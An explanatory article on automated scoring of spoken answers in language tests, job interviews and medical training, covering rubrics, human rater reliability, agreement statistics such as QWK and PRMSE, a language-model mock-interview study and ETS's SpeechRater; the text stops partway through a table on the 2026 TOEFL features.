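# Automated scoring of spoken communication skills with language models

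## What is scored in a spoken answer, and who scores it

Automated speech scoring uses software to grade how well a person speaks. The speaker records an answer or talks live to a computer, and the software returns one or more numbers for qualities such as fluency, coherence or politeness. Testing companies have used feature-based systems for years. These systems measure chosen properties of the speech, such as the length of pauses, and combine them with a statistical model. Researchers and companies now also use language models, the text-producing software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can score a transcript using a marking guide. Automated scores are used in language tests, job interviews and the training of professionals such as doctors. Developers usually judge the software by how closely its scores match those of trained human listeners.

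Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate for a shop job about a time they dealt with a difficult customer. The candidate replies:

> "So, um, last year I was in a phone shop, and a man came in, very angry, because (long pause) because his repair was late. And I said, look, it's not my fault, the factory is slow. Also I like phones, I've had, um, four of them. But then I called the factory and got him a date, and on that date it was ready. So, yeah. He was happy."

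### Fluency, coherence, relevance and politeness

Fluency is how easily speech keeps moving. A rater would notice the two ums, the silence after "because" and the restart that follows it, but the sentence about calling the factory flows smoothly. Fluency is judged from timing and sound, most of which a cleaned-up transcript leaves out.

People also use "fluency" more broadly. *The CEFR Illustrative Descriptor Scales*, part of the Council of Europe's framework for grading language ability from A1 (beginner) to C2, distinguishes a holistic sense from a technical one. In the holistic sense, a fluent speaker is articulate and has appropriate things to say. In the technical sense, fluency is talking at length without distracting breaks and long pauses. The holistic sense includes much of coherence, so the framework's own fluency scale keeps mainly to the technical sense, which timing the speech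 can help measure.

Coherence is how well the parts of an answer fit together, and a scorer judges it from the words and their order. The candidate's story has a complaint, a remedy and a result, and "but then" marks the turn, but the remark about owning four phones interrupts the story midway. If that remark came at the end, the answer would be easier to follow, although every word and pause would be the same. On the Council of Europe scale, an A2 speaker joins phrases with simple connectors such as "and" and "because", while a B2 speaker links utterances into clear discourse but may still be jumpy when speaking at length.

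Relevance is how directly the answer addresses the question, so a scorer must know the question to judge it. If the interviewer had asked why the candidate wants to sell phones, the four phones would be the most relevant part of the reply and the angry man would be the digression.

Politeness is how well the manner of speaking suits the people and the occasion. Rubrics often list it under tone, register or appropriateness. "Look, it's not my fault" would be acceptable between friends. A candidate who said it to a customer, and then retold the episode to a possible employer with no sign of regret, might lose a mark. But a rater could also reasonably hold that the candidate is reporting the episode honestly, and that only their manner towards the interviewer counts. A rater needs to know the social situation and hear the voice, because the words alone are not enough to judge politeness. The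 assessors' speaking criteria for OET (2018), an English test for health professionals, include whether the candidate's tone of voice suits the situation.

Raters who work from transcripts lack some of this evidence. Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025), in *Towards Smarter Hiring*, collected 3,890 answers from mock job interviews and had them scored on these four criteria, plus conciseness and grammar. The language models worked from transcripts, as did the three human resources managers whose scores served as the comparison. One student's transcript contains the words "playing cricket, playing cricket, travelling, travelling and volunteering". It shows the repetition, but not whether the student paused for a fifth of a second or for three seconds between the words. "Fluency" in that study therefore covers only what is visible in text, which is much less than a listener could have heard.

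### Constructs, rubrics and types of score

The construct is the ability a test is meant to measure. It has to be defined before marking, because the same answer can be good evidence of one ability and poor evidence of another. Blaming the factory hardly matters in a test of spoken English, but in a test of skill with customers it may matter more than every pause in the recording. The choice of construct also matters within language testing. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) used an archive of speeches by second-language (L2) speakers, in which raters judged how effectively each speaker would communicate with other non-native speakers. Raters who marked the same recordings for closeness to a native accent would be measuring a different construct.

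A rubric turns the construct into instructions by describing in writing what each score level means. ETS, the American organisation that runs the TOEFL test of English, publishes an example in its *Speaking Scoring Guide*. In the TOEFL task "Take an Interview", the test taker answers four questions from a simulated interviewer, and each answer receives a score from 0 to 5. The levels are summarised below.

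| Score | Response to the question | Delivery | Grammar and vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | On topic, well elaborated | Good conversational pace, natural pauses, easy to understand | Range and accuracy allow precise meanings |
| 4 | On topic, elaborated, perhaps short of good connectors | Generally good pace, some pausing, the odd word takes effort | Adequate for general meanings most of the time |
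| 3 | Generally on topic, limited elaboration | Choppy, with frequent or long pauses and many fillers; sometimes hard to understand | Limits noticeably restrict precision and clarity |
| 2 | Minimally connected to the question | Meaning often difficult to make out | Very limited range |
| 1 | Only vaguely connected to the question | Mostly unintelligible | Mainly isolated words or phrases |
| 0 | No response, no English, or nothing to do with the question | Entirely unintelligible | None to judge |

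Relevance appears at every level, but coherence appears only in a remark about connectors at level 4. Pausing is not mentioned below level 3, presumably because pace matters less when a listener cannot make out the meaning. Politeness is absent, so even an accurate speaking score does not show whether a candidate is courteous in speech. The omission does not mean that ETS thinks politeness unimportant, since the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists politeness and register among the things that count in the test's email-writing task.

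Judged against the table, the phone-shop answer is on topic and has some detail, which points to a 4, but the long pause and the fillers could lower it towards a 3. The rater has to give a single score for the whole performance, called a holistic score, and the guide gives no weights for the columns. Two careful raters could therefore give different scores without either of them misreading anything.

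According to Manna and colleagues, ETS staff developed such levels by giving prototype tasks to 570 learners, sorting the responses into four groups by the speakers' general proficiency, and looking at what the more successful responses had in common. They wrote criteria based on these features, tested them on new samples and revised them. Later they added annotated benchmark answers, so that raters learn from examples as well as from descriptions like "some pausing".

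An analytic score gives each criterion its own number. IELTS, another large English test, marks speaking on pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar, and "fluency and coherence", each worth a quarter of the total. A low mark on the last criterion could come from hesitation or from muddled ideas. Pearson's *Oral Expression Scoring Rubric* (2025) defines six characteristics separately, but scorers combine them into one holistic mark from 1 to 4. Under this rubric, a response unrelated to the topic gets the letter U instead of a number, whereas Maity and colleagues graded relevance from 0 to 5 in their interview study.

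Analytic scores are plainly better for a learner who wants to know what to practise, but separate scores do not necessarily give separate information. Uehara built a measure from five properties of the recording. Four concerned pausing and speed, and the fifth was how confidently software recognised the words. Although the measure included nothing about ideas or argument, it correlated at 0.68 or higher with the human ratings on all ten criteria in the archive, including "logicality" (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). This could be because people who speak English smoothly also tend to argue well in it, or because raters form one overall impression and let it influence every score. The raw correlations are consistent with both explanations.

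### Human raters as the standard

Human scores are treated as the standard mainly because intelligibility, coherence and politeness depend on both the speaker and the listener, and no instrument measures them without listeners. A practical reason is that many scoring systems learn from human scores. Manna and colleagues write that human ratings "set the standard for machine learning".

ETS looks for experienced teachers or language specialists to rate spoken answers, trains them online and requires them to pass a certification test. At the start of each session, raters take a calibration test on the task they are about to score, and supervisors monitor their scores in real time.

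Trained raters still disagree, sometimes a lot. In the archive that Uehara analysed, about 80 trained raters scored the same 140 speeches. For fluency, the scores of two raters correlated at only 0.39 on average. A single rater's scores correlated at 0.62 on average with the mean score from all the raters. That mean was very stable, with a reliability of 0.98 out of 1, because averaging so many scores largely cancels out individual quirks, but few testing programmes could afford 80 raters per answer.

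Agreement can be much higher than this. Manna and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between human raters on TOEFL speaking responses. Stricter training probably explains some of the difference, but the material differs too. TOEFL covers the full range from beginner to expert, which makes speakers easier to rank, and seven of its eleven speaking questions only require the test taker to repeat a sentence. The archive holds open-ended role-plays by learners in a narrower range, from A2 to B2. The reliability of human raters therefore depends on the raters, the task and the speakers.

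Job interviews add another source of disagreement. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a meta-analysis with a total sample of more than 32,000, found average agreement of .74 between interviewers on the same panel and .44 between interviewers who met the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, while separate interviewers meet the candidate on different days and may draw out different answers, so part of the gap comes from the candidate's performance rather than the judges.

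Some errors also run in a consistent direction. Winke, Gass and Myford (2011), in *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study...*, gave 107 trained raters 432 recordings of TOEFL speakers. As a group, raters who had learned Spanish were more lenient towards native Spanish speakers, and the same was true of raters who had learned Chinese and native Chinese speakers. This is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. Averaging scores removes the peculiarities of individual raters, but a bias that most of the raters share remains in the average and is learned by any software trained on it.

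### How software receives the answer

Speech recognition software turns audio into a written transcript, often with the start and end time of each word. A program can use these times to recover the pauses that the words alone leave out. In transcript-based scoring, a language model receives the transcript and a rubric and returns a score. A speech language model takes audio as input along with text, so in principle it has access to hesitation and tone of voice.

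Either kind of model can work zero-shot, without training on scored examples of the task. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (2026) tested the speech language model Qwen-Audio-Instruct this way, grading learners' accuracy, fluency, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and completeness. The alternative is fine-tuning, or further training on responses that humans have already scored. *Rubric-Guided Fine-tuning of SpeechLLMs* (2026) fine-tuned a related model, Qwen2-Audio, using ratings from several people per recording. A fine-tuned model can pick up its raters' habits, good and bad, while a zero-shot model brings whatever habits it acquired in its general training.

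### Where the scores go

Language test scores often affect who gets a university place. Manna and colleagues list admission to universities and international high schools among the intended uses of TOEFL, along with placing students in English classes and deciding when they may leave them. An applicant whose score is too low can lose a place or have to take a term of unnecessary lessons, while a student whose score is too high can end up in lectures they cannot follow. Test takers see their scores and can retake the test, and the score report also shows their best result in each section over the past two years. This helps people who were unlucky on one attempt, but it also keeps a lucky high score on the report for two years.

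In hiring, candidates may never see their score. AB Magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, describes three common formats: recorded answers to preset questions, which AI or people review later; chatbots that screen applicants, often by text; and live conversations with an artificial interviewer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes AI assessment of recorded answers as already widespread. In a 2026 survey of 2,950 active job seekers, reported in Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 70% of candidates had no clear notice beforehand that AI would evaluate them. Fortune (2026) reported that about half of those who completed an AI interview had heard nothing back, but gave no comparison figure for human interviewers. Without a score, a wrongly rejected candidate has nothing to appeal against. The employer does not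 discover the mistake either, because it never sees how rejected candidates would have done the job.

In professional training, a score often serves only as feedback. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring...*, had 92 medical students in Beijing each interview a simulated patient aloud for up to 15 minutes. A language model and one of ten faculty members scored every student, with half the score for the information gathered and half for communication. The faculty had a brief orientation but no formal calibration, and differences in how severely they scored accounted for 52% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the communication scores they gave.

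A wrong mark in a practice session sends a student to work on the wrong thing, but a teacher or the next session can correct that. A wrong mark in a final examination could hold back a competent student or pass one who cannot talk to patients. Gao and colleagues therefore accept their system for practice but not for making high-stakes decisions on its own. Its errors still mattered in practice sessions, because the model tended to mark the weakest students more generously than the faculty did, and those students have the most to gain from an accurate low mark.

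## How agreement between machine and human scores is measured

A program can match human raters in one respect and fail badly in another, so the value of a claim of agreement depends on the statistic used to support it. Suppose a trained rater scores five job candidates' answers from 0 to 5, and three programs score the same answers.

| Candidate | Human rater | Reversed | Generous | One Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
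| Ana | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Chen | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dina | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Emil | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **2** |

The human rater and the Reversed program have the same mean, yet they rank the candidates in opposite order. An employer who hired the top scorer would take Emil on the rater's scores and Ana on the program's. The Generous program adds a point to everybody, and One Swap only exchanges Ben and Chen. Six common statistics give very different pictures of the three programs. (For now, the last row assumes that the human scores contain no error.)

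| Statistic | Reversed | Generous | One Swap | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | −1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | −1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional reduction in mean squared error | −3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |

### What each statistic measures

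Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding a point to every score doesn't change the correlation, so the Generous program gets a perfect 1. That is fine if only the ranking matters, but with a pass mark of 3, the human rater passes two candidates and the Generous program passes three. A variant, Spearman's correlation, uses ranks instead of scores.

Kendall's tau compares candidates two at a time. Five candidates make ten pairs, and One Swap puts nine of them in the same order as the human rater and one in the opposite order. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. A tau of 0.20 means that two scorers agree on the order of about 60% of pairs and disagree on 40%. Guessing would give 50% each. Tied scores make this conversion approximate.

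Kappa statistics correct for the agreement that two scorers would reach by chance. Ordinary kappa counts only exact matches, so a 3 against a 4 is as bad as a 0 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) gives partial credit, which shrinks with the square of the gap. On a scale from 0 to 5, a gap of one point costs 1/25 of the credit, a gap of two points costs 4/25, and a gap of five points costs all of it. The formula comes down to this:

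> QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between paired scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

To find the chance figure, pair every human score with every program score, which gives 25 combinations here. For the Generous program the average squared gap is 1 for the real pairs and 5 for all 25 combinations, so QWK is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, uses an approximation that shows how QWK relates to correlation:

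> QWK ≈ correlation × 2 × SD₁ × SD₂ / (SD₁² + SD₂² + (difference in means)²)

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, which measure their spread. The fraction equals 1 when the means and spreads match, and is smaller otherwise. QWK is therefore at most about equal to the correlation, and it is lower when a program's scores are too high or too low overall, or when it gives extreme scores too rarely.

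Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the typical size of the difference between machine and human scores, in points on the scale, with large differences counting extra. It is the square root of the average squared difference. An RMSE of 1 is much more serious on a scale from 0 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 100.

The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the difference between the mean machine score and the mean human score, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores or by a pooled standard deviation. It measures only whether the machine is lenient or severe overall, so the Reversed program, the worst of the three, has a perfect SMD of 0.

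All five of these statistics compare a program with the scores that raters actually gave, including the raters' mistakes. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares it with the true score instead, meaning the average that an answer would get from an unlimited number of raters. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, define it this way:

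> PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

Nobody can observe true scores, but PRMSE can be estimated from two human scores for a sample of the answers. If single ratings have a variance of 1.0 and two raters correlate at 0.6, then 0.6 of the variance comes from real differences between answers and 0.4 from rater error. If a program's mean squared error against one rater is 0.55, the rater's error accounts for 0.40 of that and the program for the other 0.15, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. A negative value, like the Reversed program's, means that giving everyone the average score would have been more accurate.

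A true score in this sense is still a human opinion, though a very stable one, so a program with a PRMSE of 1 would reproduce the raters' consensus.

### The mock-interview study

The difference between matching a mean and matching a ranking matters a great deal in Maity and colleagues' study of mock job interviews. Taplingua, a startup that prepares students for interviews, supplied the 3,890 recorded answers, all by L2 English speakers in Asia. 1,421 answers replied to "Tell me about yourself", 1,291 dealt with strengths and weaknesses, 989 with hobbies, and 189 with what the student would discuss with the company's chief executive. The answers averaged around 70 words. The researchers transcribed them with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software.

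The three human resources managers, hired through the freelancing platform Upwork, scored every transcript from 0 to 5 on all six criteria, and the researchers averaged their scores. Nine language models scored the same transcripts zero-shot. In a single prompt, the researchers told the model to act as a mentor, defined each criterion in one sentence, and requested a score, a list of errors and suggestions for improvement. The managers received instructions in a similar format. The prompt described only the two ends of each scale, for example 0 for "disfluent" and 5 for "exceptionally fluent", so each scorer had to decide what a 2 or a 3 meant.

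The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, four older OpenAI models and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Seven of the nine gave higher scores than the managers on every criterion. The weakest, text-ada-001, gave an average of 4.03 for coherence, while the managers gave 2.31. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo came much closer to the managers' scores.

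| Criterion | Managers' mean | GPT-3.5 Turbo mean | GPT-4 Turbo mean | GPT-3.5 Turbo tau | GPT-4 Turbo tau | Kappa among managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.16 | 2.49 | 2.44 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Coherence | 2.31 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Tone/politeness | 3.35 | 3.31 | 3.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Relevance | 2.52 | 2.84 | 2.79 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Conciseness | 2.36 | 2.04 | 2.23 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
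| Grammar | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Maity and colleagues conclude that the two GPT models can produce evaluations "comparable to those of expert human evaluators". The table gives some support for this if "comparable" means a similar average, especially on politeness, where GPT-4 Turbo averaged 3.38 and the managers 3.35. There is much less support if it means similar scores for the same people. A tau of 0.19 for coherence means that GPT-4 Turbo and the managers ordered roughly 60% of pairs of candidates the same way, and even on politeness they agreed on only about 72%. The study follows a convention that calls a tau of 0.2 "moderate" and anything from 0.3 up "strong", which makes the agreement sound better than it was.

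The averages also understate the errors on individual questions. On fluency, GPT-4 Turbo scored answers about strengths and weaknesses 0.79 points higher than the managers did, and answers about meeting the chief executive 0.73 points lower. These errors partly cancel, leaving an overall gap of 0.28. A student's fluency score would have depended heavily on which question the interviewer asked.

Politeness has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4 Turbo scored the self-introductions 0.25 points too high and the answers about strengths and weaknesses 0.23 points too low. Both the model and the managers gave their highest average politeness score to the self-introductions and their lowest to strengths and weaknesses, so the tau of 0.44 may partly reflect differences between questions rather than between candidates.

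Inconsistent scoring by the managers is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4 Turbo's low tau on coherence. The managers agreed with each other almost as well on coherence as on any other criterion, yet it was the criterion on which GPT-4 Turbo's scores agreed least with theirs. Agreement among the managers ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of ordinary kappa for three or more raters. These values can't be compared directly with the model's tau, because the study gives no kappa between a model and a manager and no tau between two managers.

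The researchers also tried a separate prompt for each criterion, and few-shot prompting with the two GPT models, using two, four or eight scored answers as examples. They report no improvement across all the criteria from separate prompts and no substantial improvement from examples. They do not give the figures, so a gain on one or two criteria is still possible.

Both GPT models were worse than the managers at finding errors. They missed repetitions and abrupt jumps between ideas, and their advice tended to be general, while the managers pointed to specific phrases and suggested rewordings. Politeness was again the exception, with GPT-4 Turbo doing almost as well as the managers. Maity and colleagues recommend having a person check the output. Their evidence supports that recommendation better than it supports the word "comparable".

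### The reliability ceiling

Human ratings contain error, so even a perfect scorer could not reach a correlation of 1 with them. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, treats each rating as a true score plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores.

The ICNALE Global Rating Archive, the collection of 140 speeches that Uehara analysed, shows how much this matters. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater is 0.371. If ratings have a total variance of 1, then 0.371 of it comes from real differences between speeches and 0.629 from error. Averaging the scores of several raters leaves the first part alone, but it divides the error variance by the number of raters. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which *k* is the number of raters and *r* the reliability of one:

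> reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

For three raters the result is 1.113 / 1.742, or about 0.64, and for 80 raters it is 0.979. (Uehara measured the figure for 80 raters and worked back to the figure for one.)

If a scorer reports every speaker's true score exactly, its correlation with the average human rating is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance equals the variance of the true scores, because random errors are unrelated to true scores. The correlation therefore simplifies to the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the average ratings, which is the square root of reliability.

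| Raters averaged | Reliability for fluency | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 0.60 would therefore be close to perfect against one of these raters, and mediocre against all 80.

Uto shows that the same ceiling applies to QWK if the scorer also matches the mean and spread of the human scores. To check this, Uto simulated 1,000 responses with two raters each and added increasing amounts of error. With the most error, the formula predicted a ceiling of 0.806, and a scorer given every true score reached 0.797.

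A program meant to replace one rater needs a different target, the agreement that one more human would have with the average score. Uto derives this as the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the average's reliability. For fluency in the ICNALE archive, it comes to 0.60, close to the 0.62 that Uehara found by averaging over the actual raters. The median rater did better, at 0.73, so some very inconsistent raters must pull the mean down. Uehara's fluency scorer reached 0.82, which is higher than all of these figures but still well below 0.99.

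A program can agree with human scores more closely than two humans agree with each other and still be a worse scorer than a human. Developers often treat the agreement between two humans as the upper limit and report that their program has passed it, but they usually compare the program with an average of human ratings, which contains less error than a single rating. Uto illustrates this with ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners that each have two human scores. Across six criteria, the two humans agreed at an average QWK of 0.50, and a standard language-model scorer reached 0.54 against their average. Another human would have been expected to reach 0.58 against that average, and a perfect scorer 0.82.

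All of this assumes that raters make independent errors. Averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share, so, as Uto warns, the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one. A program that learned the bias could even match the ratings more closely while measuring speaking skill less accurately.

The same formulas allow a rough check on the mock-interview study. If managers who disagreed did so at random, Fleiss's kappa would equal the reliability of one manager, and a fourth manager's scores should correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.69 on coherence and 0.59 on politeness. If scores are normally distributed, GPT-4 Turbo's taus correspond to correlations of about 0.29 and 0.64, respectively. The model may therefore have been about as good as one more manager on politeness, although real disagreements are more often small than random, which would raise the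 correlation expected of a fourth manager. The model fell far short of that level on coherence and well short on the other four criteria.

### Thresholds for acceptable agreement

In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out guidelines for high-stakes tests in which automated scores complement human ones. All three worked at ETS. Casabianca and colleagues describe three limits from this framework that have become common in practice:

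- QWK or correlation between program and human scores of at least 0.70
- QWK between program and human less than 0.10 below the QWK between two humans
- SMD between program and human scores below 0.15

The limit is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the program accounts for roughly half of the variance in the human scores. Williamson and colleagues did not intend the three limits to be enough on their own, and they list other evidence that a testing programme should gather, including how automated scores relate to independent measures and affect subgroups of test takers.

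GPT-4 Turbo would have failed the correlation standard in the mock interviews, because none of its tau values corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.70. Its average scores, where it did best, were still probably too far from the managers' averages on half of the criteria (fluency, coherence and relevance). Those gaps would meet the SMD limit only if the managers' scores had a standard deviation of at least 1.8 points, which is implausibly wide for scores from 0 to 5.

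However, a fixed limit of 0.70 is harder to meet when the human ratings are less reliable, which is a serious weakness. Even a perfect scorer would fail against a single fluency rater from the ICNALE archive, because the highest correlation it could reach is 0.61. To pass against the average of three raters, a scorer would need to correlate with true scores at about 0.88, compared with only 0.71 against the average of 80. The limit on the drop from human agreement has the opposite fault, because it is easier to meet when raters agree less. Two ICNALE raters correlate at about 0.39 on fluency, so if QWK were similar, a program could pass with 0.30. Using both limits helps, but collecting more ratings for each answer in the evaluation sample would help more.

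The range of ability among the speakers affects QWK, just as it affects agreement between human raters. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena give an example in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*. One rater scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3, for a QWK of 0.50. If both raters give the last essay a 4 instead of a 3, QWK rises to nearly 0.8, although they still disagree about the first two by the same amount. QWK rises because the scores are more spread out, which makes the same disagreement smaller relative to the disagreement expected by chance. A developer can therefore raise QWK just by testing a program on speakers with a wider range of ability.

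The way two human scores are combined can decide whether a program passes. Doewes and colleagues trained scoring models on a public set of essays with two human scores each. For one essay question, a model reached a QWK of 0.66 when they averaged the human scores, which is below the limit, and 0.74 when they added them, which is above it. The difference probably comes from rounding, since a sum is just twice an average, but rounding the average to a whole score discards the half points. Doewes and colleagues instead attribute it to the longer scale. Ordinary kappa was lower with the summed scores, because exact matches are harder to achieve on a scale with more levels.

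PRMSE does not depend on rater error, and Casabianca and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.70. Good results on the older statistics do not guarantee a good PRMSE. The researchers found one test question that would have easily passed the older limits, with a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, but had a PRMSE of only 0.25.

They also examined what a given PRMSE means for test takers. They added random noise to the automated scores for one writing question on an English test for school pupils, then recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. Before they added noise, the PRMSE was 0.99, and 99.3% of pupils were placed at the same one of four performance levels as under human scoring on the full 32-question test, and 98.8% on a 16-question version. When the noise lowered PRMSE to 0.46, those figures fell to 96.8% and 90.0%.

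Another condition shifted the scores up by more than half a standard deviation and added no noise. QWK was still 0.78, well above the limit, but almost 8% of pupils changed level on the short version. The SMD limit would have detected this error.

Casabianca and colleagues conclude that the PRMSE a program needs depends on how much of the final result it determines. On the shortest version of their test, replacing human scores with automated ones had some effect on pupils' results even at a PRMSE of 0.98, although the question was worth less than 9% of the available points. In a job interview that consists of a few recorded answers, all scored by a program, each scoring error would affect the result far more.

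## How established speaking tests score speech automatically

In late 2006, years before language models could score spoken English, ETS began using a system named SpeechRater to score the speaking section of a TOEFL practice exam. TOEFL's current scoring software still measures many of the same things. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses* (Higgins et al., 2011) describes SpeechRater's original design.

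Earlier systems had mostly scored people reading a passage aloud or answering questions with few possible answers, so their words were roughly predictable. SpeechRater scored people talking freely about a topic, so it had to recognize their words before it could measure how well they spoke.

### Inside SpeechRater

SpeechRater first runs speech recognition on each answer. Other programs then compute features of fluency, pronunciation, vocabulary diversity and grammar. Recognition errors affect these features, since a misrecognised word can look like a mistake in grammar or vocabulary. ETS trained the recogniser in a later version on more than 800 hours of non-native speech, which should make such errors rarer.

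A filtering model sets aside recordings that SpeechRater cannot validly score. In a practice exam, some recordings have faulty audio or loud background noise, and others contain no response because the test taker had little reason to answer. Without the filter, SpeechRater could return a score for a recording that contains only background noise, such as the sound of an electric fan.

The scoring model then estimates the score a human rater would give. It is usually a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Developers choose the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between the model's scores and human raters' scores on a set of answers.

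Loukina and Yoon, who both worked on SpeechRater, describe how developers decide which features to include and how much weight to give each. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to either decision. Many features overlap, and a regression that includes two overlapping ones may fit the human scores best with a negative weight on a feature that ought to raise the score. ETS might then have to tell a test taker that speaking in longer runs had lowered their score. Developers can use fitting methods that forbid weights with the wrong sign, though this may reduce accuracy.

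Finally, an aggregation model adds up the scores for the six answers in the practice exam. It reports a total and a range in which the test taker's score probably lies. SpeechRater doesn't round until it converts the total to the 0 to 30 reporting scale. Six answers at 3.4 add up to 20.4, whereas rounding each to 3 first would give 18.

### A worked score

The job candidate's answer about the angry man in the phone shop has 68 words, 50 of them different. Suppose it lasted 34 seconds, or 120 words a minute, and the pause after "because" was the only long silence. A very simple scorer might use the three features below. The averages and weights are invented. The scorer first calculates how many standard deviations each feature is above or below its average, which puts words per minute and silences on a common scale.

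| Feature | This answer | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 120 | 130 | 20 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| Long silences | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.30 |
| Different words | 50 | 45 | 10 | +0.5 | 0.2 | +0.10 |

If the average human score is 3, the result is:

> Score = 3.00 − 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 3.20

An advantage of the feature-based approach is that anyone can see how the 3.20 was calculated and what the scorer ignores. Moving the remark about owning four phones to the end, or saying "sorry, it's not my fault" instead of "look, it's not my fault", would not change any of the three features, so the score would stay the same. But reciting the same 68 words at 140 words a minute would raise the score to 3.60, which rounds to 4. Real systems use many more features, so their scores are harder to inflate,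 but they can still reward only the qualities that some feature measures.

Regression also pulls scores towards the middle. If a model's scores correlate with human scores at 0.70, their standard deviation is only about 70% of the human one, because the model cannot predict the rest of the variation. Uto's approximation would then give a quadratic weighted kappa of about 0.66, so the model would fall below a minimum of 0.70 even though its correlation meets it. Developers can fix this by stretching the scores to match the human spread. The ranking stays the same and kappa rises to about 0.70, but the root mean squared error grows from 0.71 to 0.77 of a standard deviation, so a test taker might reasonably prefer the unstretched scores.

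### From the practice exam to the real test

Higgins and colleagues considered SpeechRater good enough for practice but not for the real TOEFL. SpeechRater's scores still agreed less closely with human ratings than two human raters agreed with each other, and it did not measure intonation or how appropriately a speaker developed the topic.

ETS spent the next several years working on these gaps. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) describes features for prosody, content and discourse, new filters, and a better method of choosing features for the regression. ETS put this version into use in 2016.

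On 1 August 2019, ETS began using SpeechRater alongside human raters on the real test, with one person and the software each scoring every spoken answer. According to a presentation by Cook, the software assessed pronunciation, fluency, vocabulary and grammar, while the human rater evaluated content, meaning and language use. TOEFL Resources, an independent blog, reported from ETS events that the two scores had equal weight and that a second person checked the answer if the scores differed a lot. ETS did not use SpeechRater when a test taker asked for a score review.

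My Speaking Score's *Humans vs Machines in TOEFL Speaking Scoring* describes two other ways to divide the work. In one, the machine only confirms the human score, and in the other, the machine and the human score different aspects of the answer. The second seems to make the best use of both, since software is good at counting pauses and people are good at following an argument.

In 2021 Davis and Papageorgiou studied ways to combine human and machine scores for TOEFL speaking responses. Human raters gave separate scores for delivery, language use and topic development, and SpeechRater scored the first two. The researchers combined these scores in three ways, and every combination was at least as reliable as a single holistic human score. They attribute this mainly to the larger number of observations behind each combined score. But combining only human scores gave the highest reliability,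 and reliability fell steadily as machine scores replaced human ones. The study therefore strongly supports using machine scores alongside human raters, but offers only weak support for replacing those raters.

### TOEFL since January 2026

According to ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026), its AI scoring engine now scores the spoken answers in the TOEFL iBT, which it relaunched on 21 January 2026, and ETS uses human ratings to train and check the engine.

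The new speaking section takes about eight minutes and has two tasks. In Listen and Repeat, test takers repeat seven sentences. In Take an Interview, they answer four questions, with 45 seconds for each answer. Manna and colleagues give examples of the features that the engine uses for each task.

| Aspect of performance | Listen and Repeat | Take an Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Speaking rate, length of runs without pauses, number of pauses and hesitations | The same |
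| Intelligibility | Correct pronunciation, natural rhythm and stress | The same |
| Accuracy of repetition | Correctly repeated words, similarity to the original sentence | Not applicable |
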